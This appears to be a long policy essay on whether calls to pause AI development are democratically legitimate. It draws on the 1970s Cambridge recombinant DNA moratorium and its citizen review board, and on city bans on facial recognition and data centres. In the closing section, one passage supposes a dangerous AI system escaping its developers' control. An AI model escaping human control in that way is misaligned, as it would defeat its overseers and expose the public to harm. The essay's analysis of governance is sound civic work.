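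Living people don't agree with one another either. A patient with an untreatable disease may want AI research to go faster. Ord wrote about what "we" could do once humanity was safe, and Cremer and Kemp asked who "we" was.

A group with active supporters has a somewhat better claim to democratic legitimacy than a list of names. The activist group PauseAI runs a public chat server, and Holly Elmore, the founder of its US branch, has spoken at a street protest, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Supporters can argue with the leaders of such a group or leave it, so the leaders have someone to answer to. But these supporters are a tiny part of the public whose lives a pause would affect.

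Rubenstein doubts that representation is the right standard for most advocacy. In one survey, fewer than a tenth of international aid groups claimed to speak for the global South or its organisations. Accusing a group of representing people badly is a weak objection if it wasn't trying to represent them. This seems right for a scientist who only publishes a warning. Montanaro's conditions matter more when someone tells legislators what humanity wants and they believe it.

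### Why a favourable poll is not a mandate

When asked who authorised them, pause advocates sometimes cite a poll, such as the Future of Life Institute's finding that 64% agreed with its 2025 statement. This is a reasonable reply to the charge that only a fringe wants a pause. Cremer and Kemp themselves wanted more surveys, because they thought experts should know the public's moral intuitions before dismissing them.

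But people who answer a poll don't choose anyone to act for them. They respond to a statement they can't amend, and they can't withdraw their support from whoever cites it later. Someone who agrees that superintelligence should wait has not said who should enforce the wait, how much inspection would be tolerable, or what to do if another country refuses. Voters can also depart from a general view when they consider a detailed measure. Polls had shown support for requiring advance approval of police surveillance tools, for example, but San Francisco voters loosened that requirement in 2024.

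Even a perfectly worded poll wouldn't settle Estlund's question. If most people agree with an expert, legislators have a reason to act, but the expert doesn't gain the right to act in their place.

### The companies are unelected too

Pause advocates make the same charge against AI companies, as the 2023 signatories did in their line about "unelected tech leaders". Without a pause, it is mostly company executives who decide how fast to build AI. OpenAI had written that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and for the most advanced developers to limit the growth of the computing power they used. The signatories replied, "We agree. That point is now." In practice, OpenAI's own leaders were judging when that point had come.

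The companies can reasonably argue that in a free society people do not need a mandate to start a business or do research, and that those who want to stop them have to justify it. Customers can leave and courts can award damages. These checks work well for a word processor but much less well for a product that could injure people who never bought it, since they have no contract to cancel, and damages are no use after a catastrophe.

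Anyone who worries about unaccountable experts deciding for everyone should therefore worry at least as much about a laboratory's decision to train a model as about a petition against it, because the laboratory can act without asking anybody. The executives' lack of a mandate does not give their opponents one, but it does strengthen the case for giving the decision to someone voters can remove.

Critics answer that the two sides are often the same people. Musk, one of the 2023 letter's most famous signatories, had co-founded OpenAI. PC Gamer reported that the Musk Foundation gave the Future of Life Institute about €3.5 million in 2021 and was its largest listed donor, though Reuters corrected its own story to call the foundation a major donor, not the primary one. Open Philanthropy, which paid for fellows in Congress, was also an early backer of OpenAI. The technology millionaire Jaan Tallinn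 co-founded Kemp's own research centre, and Musk was an adviser to it. By September 2026 the heads of the AI companies were also asking for slower progress.

Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian of existential risk, thought longtermists' own history discredited their alarm about AI. In Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, Torres accused them of promoting advanced AI as "this messianic thing that's going to save humanity". In Torres's account, billionaires believed this, companies started to build the technology, and the same movement then became alarmed at how fast they were moving.

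In *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, Spinellis suspected that a limit set at GPT-4 would mainly stop OpenAI, while rivals that employed some of the signatories caught up. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Reuters that he found such suspicions "quite hilarious" and that Musk had played no part in drafting the letter.

These connections are a good reason to read the terms of any pause closely, especially the threshold, which can favour whichever company is just below it. But even if Torres is right about who started the race, those people can still be right that it has become dangerous, so the connections don't justify dismissing the demand.

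Company-led consultation doesn't solve the problem either. The Internet Governance Project asked whether Anthropic was sincere about wanting outside views and said it looked forward to an invitation. Even if the invitation came, Anthropic would still be choosing whom to consult.

### The same test for the ACLU

The charge, as critics of the pause usually put it, would also apply to the groups behind the city bans. Boston's voters did not elect the ACLU of Massachusetts and could not remove it. It belonged to a national organisation with a model surveillance bill, cited its own polling, and wanted a rule that would bind officials who disagreed. The complaint about uncheckable judgements also has a counterpart in Boston, where some councillors misunderstood the error rates that a technical expert presented to them. Montanaro's warning about donors applies too, since the ACLU, like the Future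 of Life Institute, depends on gifts.

The Boston case looks even more troubling by Rubenstein's standard. Outside groups did some of the legal drafting, and the ban's supporters supplied the invited panel. This is fairly similar to what Enough and Global Witness did in Washington.

The case that Boston's ban was still democratic must rest on something other than the advocates' credentials, most obviously the council's role. Councillors questioned the police commissioner, amended the text after a working session that the police attended, and later had to face the voters. The coalition also included people whom the software put at risk, some of whom could not vote. Montanaro thinks a democracy needs this kind of self-appointed representation.

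Pause advocates seldom have ties as close as the ACLU's to a specific group of people, so the ACLU has the better claim to speak for others. But both were private parties asking for a rule that somebody else would have to make. If it is acceptable for a civil liberties group in Boston to do that, a computer scientist in Montreal may do it too.

### Who would run the pause?

The charge becomes much more serious once a government agrees to a pause. Deciding which models are too powerful, inspecting the companies and certifying that development may resume are technical jobs, so experts would do them, and they would no longer be petitioners. Cremer and Kemp, borrowing from the political theorist Hélène Landemore, define an elite as people whom a random draw would be unlikely to pick and who have decision-making power. Scientists who write open letters already meet the first condition, and they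 would also meet the second if they licensed AI models.

Most of the pause calls are vague on this point. Mitchell complained in 2023 that it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4". Under the 2025 statement, a prohibition could end only with a "broad scientific consensus", but a consensus has no defined membership, and voters cannot remove the scientists who form it. If a legislature copied the phrase into law, the body that decided which scientists counted would have a large share of the power to end the ban. If no elected body could overrule it, that would be technocracy in the strict sense, however good the scientists were.

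Elected governments can create a version of the same problem. The Internet Governance Project reported that in June 2026 the Trump administration issued an executive order telling agencies to develop a classified process for deciding when a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers could voluntarily give the government confidential access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier plan had allowed 90 days.

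The officials who set this threshold answer to an elected president, unlike a self-selected panel of scientists. But the government keeps the threshold secret, so outsiders cannot criticise it. The Internet Governance Project compared the order with the government's treatment of encryption, which the state classified as a weapon in the 1970s and then tried for decades to keep out of civilian hands. Some secrecy about dangerous capabilities is defensible, but a secret definition of which products the state may examine is harder to defend.

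The slowdown that the AI companies endorsed in September 2026 does worse, because their executives control it. The outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit can report what they find but cannot order anyone to stop. The phrase "unaccountable technocrats" fits those executives better than it fits the people who signed the letters.

US officials had also considered rules for AI comparable to those the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies to drugs. Drug approval is probably the most familiar kind of expert gatekeeping that the public accepts. A company can't normally sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA's scientists have reviewed the company's trials and the agency has found the drug safe and effective. Patients don't vote on the decision, and few of them could follow the statistics. But the FDA has this power under a statute that Congress passed and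 can amend. The president nominates the head of the agency, the Senate has to confirm the choice, and a company can challenge a refusal in court.

Estlund asked what makes an expert the boss. In *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), he insisted that the question was not rhetorical and that it can sometimes be answered satisfactorily. An FDA reviewer can answer that legislators gave her the job, set its limits and can take it away, so she does not have to say "because I know best".

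Katharine Jackson, of the University of Cincinnati's law school, would find that reply a little too simple. Under what she calls the "folk" theory of democracy, an agency acts legitimately only when it mechanically applies the voters' will as Congress has written it into statute. She finds this unbelievable as a description of how agencies work, and drug approval supports her view. Every medicine has side effects, so officials who call one "safe" have weighed its risks against its benefits, and two honest reviewers can disagree.

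An AI regulator would have at least as much discretion. Jackson instead draws on a theory of democratic representation, under which it matters whom the officials listen to and answer to, as well as what instructions the statute contains.

A regulator for advanced AI would have a harder job than the FDA in other ways. Drug reviewers can compare patients who took a medicine with patients who took a placebo, but nobody can run a controlled trial of superintelligence, because there is only one civilisation to test it on. Tests on weaker models help only as far as the results carry over to stronger ones. A pause would also hold up a whole line of research, whereas an FDA refusal usually keeps one product off the market. Many of the people qualified to judge have worked for AI companies or taken money from donors with a stake in the decision, so strict conflict-of-interest rules would shrink an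 already small pool of experts.

Pause advocates could meet much of this objection by saying who should hold each power. A legislature could define the purpose of a pause, require an agency to propose the threshold in public, let companies and citizens challenge it in court, and keep the final decision for itself. People who fear unaccountable regulators would want the pause to lapse unless legislators voted to renew it, while those who fear catastrophe would want it to continue until legislators voted to end it. Either way, scientists would advise on safety, but legislators would have to take public responsibility for the decision. Cremer and Kemp would also have assemblies of ordinary citizens consider the experts' proposals before anyone acted on them.

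## Can citizens without technical training judge a risk that experts raise?

In 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted part of the genetic research at Harvard and MIT while a board of residents considered whether it was safe. This was close to what Cremer and Kemp propose. Biologists had halted some of the same research themselves two years earlier, which allows a fairly direct comparison between a pause called by experts and one imposed by a council.

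### The scientists' pause

The research involved combining genetic material into recombinant DNA and putting it into a host, usually the bacterium *E. coli*, which copies the DNA as it multiplies. *E. coli* also lives in the human gut and can exchange genes with bacteria that cause disease. Scientists at a 1973 conference were worried enough about this to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into it.

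The Academy's committee, led by Paul Berg of Stanford University, published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* in the journal *Science* on 26 July 1974 (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974). The committee asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop recombinant DNA molecules spreading. One type could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses, including ones that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself.

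The eleven signatories conceded that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium.

Berg's letter was easier to obey than the AI pause letter of 2023. A biologist could generally tell whether Berg's letter covered her next experiment, but nobody could say exactly which AI systems were more powerful than GPT-4. Berg and his fellow signatories also worked in the field and promised to follow the pause themselves, and several of them had done the experiments that the letter cited.

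The letter also called for an international meeting of scientists, which took place at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. *Eine Kontroverse auf Tape* (Leber, 2025), a history of how the controversy became famous, counts 155 participants. Most were molecular biologists, but 16 journalists, three lawyers and a medical ethicist also came. After three days they agreed to lift the moratorium and draw up safety guidelines.

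Scheffler (2025) points out in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that by then the question was under what conditions the research should go ahead, not whether it should. Science for the People, a left-wing scientists' group whose Boston chapter had no representative at the meeting, insisted in an open letter to the participants that such decisions "cannot be made without public participation."

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, released its guidelines on 23 June 1976. A committee of mostly biomedical researchers had drafted them. The guidelines ranked experiments by hazard and set two kinds of containment. Physical containment ran from P1, the lightest, to P4, which required air locks and showers. Biological containment meant using a host unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. The guidelines applied to researchers with federal funding but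 not to private industry.

### The council's pause

Cambridge held its first hearing on the day the guidelines came out. Harvard wanted to turn two rooms into a P3 laboratory, with $500,000 from the NIH. Scheffler found that the university had announced a public meeting in a local newspaper's classified ads without mentioning recombinant DNA. Few people came. But some Harvard biologists, including Ruth Hubbard and the Nobel laureate George Wald, objected to the plan, and in June the Boston Phoenix, a local weekly, put the dispute on its cover.

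Mayor Alfred Vellucci read the article. He was a populist who had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking, and he was happy to fight the university again. At the hearings he asked whether the work belonged in one of the most densely populated cities in the country. He recalled waking up as a boy to find millions of dead fish in the Charles River, and complained that Harvard put chemicals into sewers that overflowed into the same river. Vellucci made the biologists discuss drains, when they had mostly discussed what happened inside laboratories.

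The council became involved largely because the experts disagreed. According to a Cambridge Day retrospective, Councillor Saundra Graham said there must be "a great division" among scientists if politicians, "us who are known to make crazy decisions", had to settle the matter. The hearings were not neutral. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976) complained that Harvard's representatives had arranged the list of speakers on both sides. In Boston in 2020, supporters of the facial recognition ban supplied the invited panel.

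On 7 July the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium. It probably covered only P3 and P4 experiments, because Science for the People wrote that autumn that it did and complained that lower-level work could continue. Scheffler and Leber both describe it as covering all recombinant DNA work. The council later extended the moratorium by three months and then by another 30 days.

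The delay lasted about seven months, roughly as long as the scientists' own moratorium before Asilomar. Elected councillors ended the delay by a recorded vote, whereas participants at an invitation-only conference lifted the scientists' moratorium.

### Nine residents

The council asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. In an August letter (City of Cambridge, 1976), Sullivan explained that he had rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two camps would spend their time trying to sway the neutral members. He had also rejected a panel of scientists because the issue was before the council due to scientists' disagreement, and it would be hard to find "knowledgeable scientists who did not have preconceived views". He therefore approached residents "from different walks of life".

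The board's members included a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board, a former mayor who was now in business, a structural engineer, a former councillor, a public health nurse and a member of a neighbourhood committee. It also had an infectious disease doctor and Sheldon Krimsky, an academic at Tufts University who was close to Science for the People. The city's health commissioner was the first chair.

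Calling this a panel of people without technical training is a little misleading. None of the members had done biological research, but they included a doctor, a nurse and an engineer, who are used to technical evidence. Two members had held elected office in the city. Sullivan also picked everyone himself, which left room for a bias that drawing lots would have reduced.

The board had to decide whether P3 research might harm public health in Cambridge. It could demand laboratory plans, ask for reports from the universities' own safety committees and, with Sullivan's approval, hire scientific consultants. The members met twice a week for about four months and worked like a jury, hearing and questioning experts from both sides. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*, they heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25. At Boston's facial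 recognition hearing, by comparison, each expert had about three minutes.

The members wanted proof that the research was safe for the city "beyond all reasonable doubt", Scheffler reports, which is almost the same standard as in the 2023 AI letter. They concluded that nobody properly knew the risks or the advantages of the experiments, according to The Economist's *One city's concern*. Yet they agreed unanimously that P3 research could go ahead under the NIH guidelines and some extra rules. So they did not apply the reasonable-doubt standard strictly. They decided which precautions would make the remaining doubt acceptable, and biologists have no special authority to make that judgement.

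The most important extra rule required all P3 experiments to use a weakened strain of *E. coli* that rarely survived outside the laboratory. Daniel Hayes, the former mayor, who had become chair by the time the board reported, said the board took the idea from a University of Michigan study. He thought it would add "one more caution on the experiment, at not much trouble to the researcher."

The experts' reactions are the best evidence that the members understood what they had heard. Dalton's *DNA, Eventually*, a report in the student newspaper, quotes two Harvard professors on opposite sides. Matthew Meselson, who supported the research, was impressed with the board's work, although he thought its rules for P3 were strict enough to make P4 experiments safe. Wald still opposed the research and, having lost the argument, had good reason to criticize the board, but he said it had done a "highly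 successful job educating itself".

### The ordinance of 1977

The council turned the recommendations into law on 7 February 1977. Vellucci first proposed a complete ban. Dalton reports in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that when this failed, Vellucci voted for the board's rules but filed an affidavit recording his opposition. The official record therefore shows another 9–0 vote despite a disagreement.

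The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) banned experiments that needed more containment than a P3 laboratory and weakened bacteria could provide. Institutions had to test their organisms for antibiotic resistance, try to detect whether bacteria had survived in laboratory workers' bodies, and report unusual illnesses. The law required each institution's safety committee to include a city-approved community representative, and it created a city committee to review every proposed experiment. Offenders faced a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close the laboratory.

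### Did the residents get it right?

The danger turned out to be smaller than many people had feared. Cambridge Day reports no known public health crisis linked to recombinant DNA research anywhere. Leber notes that the NIH had relaxed its guidelines by the time Harvard finished its new laboratory, and that nobody ever used the laboratory for P3 experiments. So the city's additional rules probably did little to improve safety.

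The ordinance did hinder some research. David Baltimore, the Nobel Prize-winning virologist at MIT who had signed Berg's letter, complained that it forbade work that the NIH allowed. "We need to be cloning now," he told the university's provost. Harvard biologists had to borrow space at MIT or go out of state. Melvin Chalfen, the new public health commissioner, was unsympathetic and wrote that if suitably safe organisms did not yet exist, the rules were "a motivation to create them."

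In hindsight, the board did much better than the mayor, who would have banned the research, and perhaps slightly worse than the NIH. But if the residents overestimated the danger, the experts who first raised it did too. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* reports that James Watson, another signatory of the 1974 letter, came to regret supporting the moratorium.

The ordinance was the most restrictive in the country, yet it also helped to anchor the biotechnology industry in the city, which almost nobody had expected. *Consensus from Controversy* (Feldman and Lowe, 2008) describes how Biogen, looking for an American site in 1980, wanted to be near Harvard and MIT but found the neighbouring cities unpredictable. In Cambridge, one of its executives wrote, "the battle […] has been fought". Biogen accepted inspections and health monitoring but objected to annual permit reviews, because it was about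 to spend millions of dollars on a building and did not want the city to be able to withdraw permission each year.

Biogen's application also revealed that the city was no longer reliably overseeing the research, only a few years after residents had spent 100 hours working out how to control it. The review committee had lost too many members to enforce anything, and Scheffler found that a 1978 ordinance had accidentally repealed the 1977 rules. The council adopted new rules in 1981 by eight votes to one, with Vellucci opposed.

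Leber thinks historians have made too much of Cambridge. Krimsky wrote an influential history of a controversy he had taken part in, and a large archive at MIT drew later scholars to the same events. Leber also points out that the ordinance mostly followed the federal guidelines. This is a good reason not to treat the board as a revolution in democracy. It is a weaker objection to the narrower claim that residents can follow a technical dispute and reach a sensible decision, because a sensible decision may well be close to what cautious experts had already proposed.

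### Who chose the question?

Critics of Asilomar object more to the questions the scientists chose than to their answers. Sheila Jasanoff, J. Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha argued in *CRISPR Democracy* (2015), an essay on gene editing, that the conference had reduced a broad public issue to the safety of laboratory experiments, leaving out biological weapons, the deliberate release of modified organisms and the ethics of altering human beings. Hurlbut has also criticised the lesson scientists took from Asilomar, that they should identify a new technology's problems and lawmakers should respond. Under this arrangement, scientists decide which problems matter before the public is involved.

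David Baltimore described the difficulty before the conference, when he told an audience at MIT in November 1974, "We're stuck between self-interest of scientists and the public interest."

The Cambridge board took on much of the same narrow question, because Sullivan had asked it about public health and P3 laboratories. Scheffler reports that its members considered what they called "philosophical issues" outside their remit and declined to discuss them. They did broaden the discussion somewhat, by including laboratory workers' health and giving the community a seat on safety committees. But George Church, a Harvard geneticist who was doing this research at the time, told The Harvard Crimson that almost all the debate had been about accidents. He thought people had completely ignored the possibility of deliberate misuse.

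Science for the People wanted a much broader debate. In 1976 its Boston group called for a national moratorium, covering both government and industry, until there were democratic procedures for deciding about the research, a reassessment of its dangers and safer alternative techniques. The 2025 statement on superintelligence similarly made the end of a prohibition depend on both safety and public agreement. A later Science for the People essay, *Dealing With Experts*, argued that no position on technical issues is neutral, partly because scientists' careers depend on rapid discovery, and that public judgement is therefore vital. That goes too far for some questions. An experiment can show whether a strain of bacteria survives in a drain, whoever pays for it, though not who should bear the risk if the answer is uncertain.

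The defence of Asilomar is that it worked. Scientists paused their experiments before anyone was hurt, agreed on precautions within about seven months and went back to research that proved very useful. A conference about the whole future of genetic engineering might have produced nothing. Elected politicians were slower. Congress debated more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA between 1976 and 1978 and passed none.

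A narrow question may well have been the right one for a three-day meeting, but that is not a reason for scientists to have kept control of the subject afterwards, as some tried to do. When the US health secretary, Joseph Califano, added non-scientists to the NIH's advisory committee, Berg and others protested because they feared that laymen would not understand the issues, according to the National Library of Medicine. The Cambridge board is good evidence that laymen could understand them, given enough time and access to experts.

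### Panels on biometrics and AI

More recent panels have usually been larger and had less power. In 2020 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, convened the Citizens' Biometrics Council to discuss facial recognition and other technologies that use people's bodily characteristics. The institute recruited 50 members of the public from a range of backgrounds. They met first in Bristol and Manchester, then online because of the pandemic. They heard from specialists and discussed what was acceptable.

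The members made 30 recommendations. Broadly, they wanted stronger legislation, an independent body to oversee the technology, and minimum standards for its design and use. These proposals are closer to Cambridge's rules for laboratories than to Boston's ban on city use of facial recognition. But nobody had asked the members to vote on a particular ordinance, and no legislature had promised to act on their recommendations.

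Panels on AI have considered even broader subjects. In November 2023, during the week of the British government's AI Safety Summit, the campaign group Connected by Data convened a panel of 11 members of the public. They attended expert talks and called for, among other things, a global body to govern AI that would include citizens. In early 2024, Belgium's foreign ministry assembled 60 people chosen by lot while the country held the presidency of the Council of the European Union. They spent three weekends hearing from experts and writing recommendations on how the EU should approach AI.

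Neither panel had to decide whether developers should stop building more powerful models. Their work is evidence that ordinary people will spend time on AI policy and can produce usable advice. It is much weaker evidence of what people would say about a pause, because they would have to weigh a disputed chance of catastrophe against delayed medicines and lost income. The Cambridge board had an easier decision, since it was considering one level of containment and a short list of precautions.

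### Why should anyone else accept the verdict?

If a panel of 60 recommended a pause, the political philosopher Cristina Lafont would deny that the recommendation gives everyone else a reason to obey. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), she argues that letting such panels make binding decisions would require citizens to defer blindly to a few people they did not choose and cannot remove.

The members of a panel chosen by lot may resemble the population at first, but deliberation is meant to change their minds. By the end they have heard weeks of evidence that other residents haven't, so their opinions no longer mirror public opinion. A resident who disagrees with the panel may have good reasons that it rejected or never considered. Panels also split, and if 40 members favour a pause and 20 oppose it, someone who did not attend can't tell from the count alone which group she would have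 joined.

This is a strong objection to giving a panel the final say. Estlund's expert/boss fallacy also applies to the panel, because the knowledge its members gain from three weekends of study doesn't give them authority.

However, panels do not need the final say. Lafont herself supports using them to inform public debate and to challenge decisions that officials have made without enough scrutiny. A panel can also advise an elected body, as in Cambridge, where the review board's report had no legal force until nine councillors had debated it, considered 17 amendments and voted. Residents who thought the board had been too lenient or too strict knew that the councillors were responsible for the decision.

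Cambridge also went some way towards Lafont's ideal of deliberation by everyone. While the board was in session, scientists debated the risks on the radio and in a church, and supporters and opponents ran rival booths at a market. Harvard researchers set up counters in the street and invited council representatives into their laboratories. Many residents presumably ignored this, but those who were interested could hear much of the argument. The rest of the population hears much less of it when a national panel meets in one place and publishes a report.

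Politicians may use a citizen panel's advice to avoid responsibility for a decision. A council could appoint a panel, adopt all its recommendations and tell angry voters that the citizens decided. Elected members can remedy this by giving their own reasons for accepting or rejecting each recommendation.

### What carries over to AI

The Cambridge board could do its work partly because the research was easy to locate. Harvard's laboratory was a pair of rooms in a known building, with an exhaust system and drains. The people nearest to it were the most exposed to an accident, so they had an obvious claim to a say. If a dangerous AI system escaped its developers' control, living next to the data centre would hardly affect a person's exposure. Whether a city's authority extends to such a danger is a separate question.

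Recombinant DNA research was also small and depended on public money. Meselson mentioned only 12 other NIH-funded research sites. The NIH could enforce its rules by withholding grants, whereas private companies pay for most of the largest AI models. Within a few years, by Scheffler's estimate, companies accounted for at least 95% of recombinant DNA use, and the federal guidelines did not bind them. Advocates of an AI pause therefore face roughly the situation biologists faced in the early 1980s, after investors had arrived, rather than that of 1974, when a few research groups could agree to stop.

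The biologists could also use their pause to breed weaker bacteria and test whether these survived outside the laboratory. AI researchers can test existing models, but a panel considering superintelligence would have to decide how far those results apply to systems that do not yet exist. The panel would therefore need more time with experts, including some who disagree with one another about the tests.

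Even in Cambridge, councillors doubted how much a local decision could achieve. Barbara Ackermann, who guided the board's proposals through the council, thought the research was worthwhile and that the city could not prevent it anyway. "If scientists can't do it in their labs," she said, "they'll do it in their basements in Belmont," the next town over.

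## Can a city settle a question of national scope?

Barbara Ackermann's worry about the next town applies to every city law. A council's authority ends at the city boundary, but companies, police databases and dangerous software easily cross it. A council can still have an excellent claim to decide some things for its own city and almost none to decide them for the country.

### Four things a city can do

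Cities act on technology in four main ways. They can restrain their own agencies, as Boston and San Francisco did with facial recognition. They can regulate private businesses inside the city. They can control land and permits, which is how hundreds of communities have recently paused data centres, which house the computers that run AI and other online services. They can also petition a higher government, usually by passing a resolution.

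A city council has its strongest claim to democratic legitimacy when it regulates its own agencies. Boston's voters elect the councillors, pay for the police and deal with Boston officers more often than anyone else does. The city's facial recognition ban also affects some outsiders. If a Boston resident robs someone in neighbouring Quincy, a Boston detective can no longer request a search that might have helped the victim. But Quincy's police can still run their own searches, and nobody outside Boston has to change what they do.

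Rules for businesses bind companies whose owners and customers may live elsewhere. Decisions about land can have wider effects, because a developer who cannot build in one town will look for a site in another. A petition binds nobody, so a council can send one without authority over nuclear weapons or AI.

| Action | Whom it binds | Main effects on outsiders | City's claim to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
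| Restrain city agencies | City staff and contractors | A few crimes elsewhere may be harder to solve | Strong |
| Regulate private conduct in the city | Businesses operating there | Visitors gain or lose; firms based elsewhere must adapt | Fairly strong if firms can comply locally |
| Control land and permits | Owners and developers of local sites | Projects may move to other towns | Strong on noise and water, weak on what the computers do |
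| Petition higher governments | Nobody | None unless the higher government acts | None, and it needs none |

The all-affected principle gives outsiders a claim to a say in city decisions that affect them, but they cannot vote in the city. The larger the share of a decision's effects that falls on outsiders, the weaker the council's claim to be deciding for the people affected.

### Portland's rule for shops

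In September 2020, the council in Portland, Oregon, unanimously passed two ordinances on facial recognition, according to the city. One barred city bureaus from using the technology. The other applied to private businesses from January 2021 and was the first such rule in the country, according to *Portland Becomes First Jurisdiction to Ban Certain Uses of Facial Recognition* (2021), a memo by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

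The second ordinance is now part of the City of Portland's code as *Chapter 34.10 Prohibit the use of Face Recognition Technologies by Private Entities*. It covers places that offer goods, services, lodging, amusement or transport to the public, so a supermarket cannot scan customers to look for known shoplifters. It does not cover private homes or clubs. People can still unlock their own phones with their faces, and businesses can use the technology where another law requires it. Anyone injured by a material violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 a day, whichever is greater. The chapter does not assign any city inspector to look for violations.

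Portland has a good claim to make this rule even though it binds national chains. The scanning would happen to people in Portland, and a chain can comply by switching off the software in its branches there. The rule also closes a gap that Boston's ban left. The Markup's *Police say they can use facial recognition despite bans* (2021) pointed out that police can receive tips from a private company's system, and that Rite Aid, Home Depot and Walmart had all used or tested the technology in shops. Syracuse, New York, has since passed a ban that seems to cover shops too. S.T.O.P., a New York campaign group, praised the city for not waiting "for more businesses to start scanning customers' faces."

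But Portland's definition of a private entity excludes the federal government, the state of Oregon and every other local government. A federal agent may therefore scan faces in a Portland shop, even though the shop's owner is banned from doing so.

### Votes on data centres

Far more communities have voted on data centres than on facial recognition. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reported that by August 2026 most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction. Two months later, *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (ABC 10 News San Diego, 2026) put the number of local moratoria and bans close to 500. *California cities pull the plug on data centers* (Ortiz, 2026) counted at least 26 measures passed or proposed in California since June.

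By 4 November 2026, voters had decided 47 local ballot measures on data centres, and in 46 of them they favoured tighter controls. Greenwood (2026) reports these figures from the elections website Ballotpedia in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*.

Councils have been less united. In Memphis, an 18-month moratorium failed on a 6–6 tie before a 135-day one passed 7–5. Edmond, Oklahoma, voted unanimously to extend its pause until June 2027. Boise, Idaho, adopted a moratorium a week after the election, although nobody had applied to build a large data centre there. Its mayor, Lauren McLean, said she was "pulling the emergency brake" because the state had not acted.

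The official reasons for these votes concern electricity, water, noise and emissions, so the votes should not be counted as support for an AI pause. Greenwood's accounts of the measures in Edmond, Memphis, Marshalltown and Boise don't mention superintelligence. Residents could vote for a moratorium because of the noise or against it because of the jobs, whether they fear AI or want AI companies to go faster. The rules also apply to the building, whatever its computers are used for.

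So far the moratoria have hardly slowed construction. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and data centre industries, examined planned projects one by one. It found that about 21 gigawatts of capacity lay in areas with moratoria, but only about 2.3 gigawatts, in three projects, were likely to be late, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. The estimate excludes a separate pause in Texas. For comparison, SemiAnalysis expected 38 gigawatts to come online nationwide in 2027. Most moratoria did not apply to the planned project because of its site, permit or timetable.

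Tilton (2026), in *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas*, found that data centre bans are mostly in metropolitan areas, while new facilities are increasingly going to rural ones. A city that refuses a data centre may be sending it to a county with fewer planners and less bargaining power, whose residents had no vote in the city.

### Two per cent of the country

Supporters of city bans on facial recognition sometimes describe them as a national verdict, so the number of people they cover matters. EFF publishes an undated list of 17 places with bans and does not present it as complete. The list still includes New Orleans, so it reflects the situation before that city partly reversed its ban in July 2022. The 2020 census gives the population of each place and a total of 331,449,281 for the United States.

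| Places counted | Residents in 2020 | Share of US population |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 on the list | 7,003,022 | 2.1% |
| Without New Orleans | 6,619,025 | 2.0% |
| Without New Orleans and King County, Washington | 4,349,350 | 1.3% |

King County accounts for almost a third of the first total because it contains Seattle. The county's ban covers county agencies such as the sheriff's office, but Seattle's police answer to the city, so counting every county resident overstates how many people the ban protects. About half of the 4.3 million residents in the last row live in San Francisco, Boston or Portland, Oregon.

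Some of the other bans may also have been overturned, since Biometric Update's *Tally of facial recognition bans being overturned keeps growing* had reported reversals by May 2022. But the list omits some bans too, and even if those covered as many residents as the listed ones, the share would be only about 4%.

Most councils in the other 96% or more never voted on a ban, so the lack of one there doesn't mean they rejected it. The places on the list are also unusual. Several are university towns, and most are in Democratic parts of the country, so their votes are poor evidence of what the country would decide.

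### What a full ban leaves open

Residents of a city with a strict ban can still be subject to facial recognition there. State police can use it, and so can shops unless the city has a rule like Portland's.

Federal agents are the largest gap in city bans. In 2025 the news site 404 Media reported, from leaked emails, that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had given its agents a phone app called Mobile Fortify. An agent points the phone at someone's face, and the app searches government databases for a match. According to a Homeland Security document that the site later published, people could not refuse a scan, and the government would keep the photographs for 15 years, including those of US citizens.

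Boston cannot forbid federal agents from using the app on its streets. Since the early nineteenth century, the Supreme Court has held that states may not control the operations of the federal government, and a city has no more power than its state. Federal agents also answer, through the president and Congress, to a national electorate that includes Bostonians. A city council's disapproval does not make the agents' use of the app undemocratic, though that use can still be unwise or unlawful.

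A city can decline to help the federal government. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not make local officers carry out background checks on gun buyers. By the same reasoning, Congress probably could not order Boston's police to scan faces for ICE. But the rule limits only the federal government, so it does not protect cities from their own states. Louisiana law forbids refusing to help immigration agencies, so New Orleans has much less freedom to decline than Boston does.

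### When the activity moves and the danger stays

A city's ban on police facial recognition changes what happens to people there, even if every other city keeps using it. A ban on a data centre removes its noise from the neighbourhood. In both cases, removing the activity from an area also removes most of the harm it causes there.

AI training works differently. Suppose Boston banned training advanced models inside the city. A developer could rent computers in Texas instead, and Bostonians could use the finished model as soon as it was released. If the model proved dangerous, they would be about as exposed as people in Texas. Boston would have given up any jobs and tax revenue from the training for almost no added safety.

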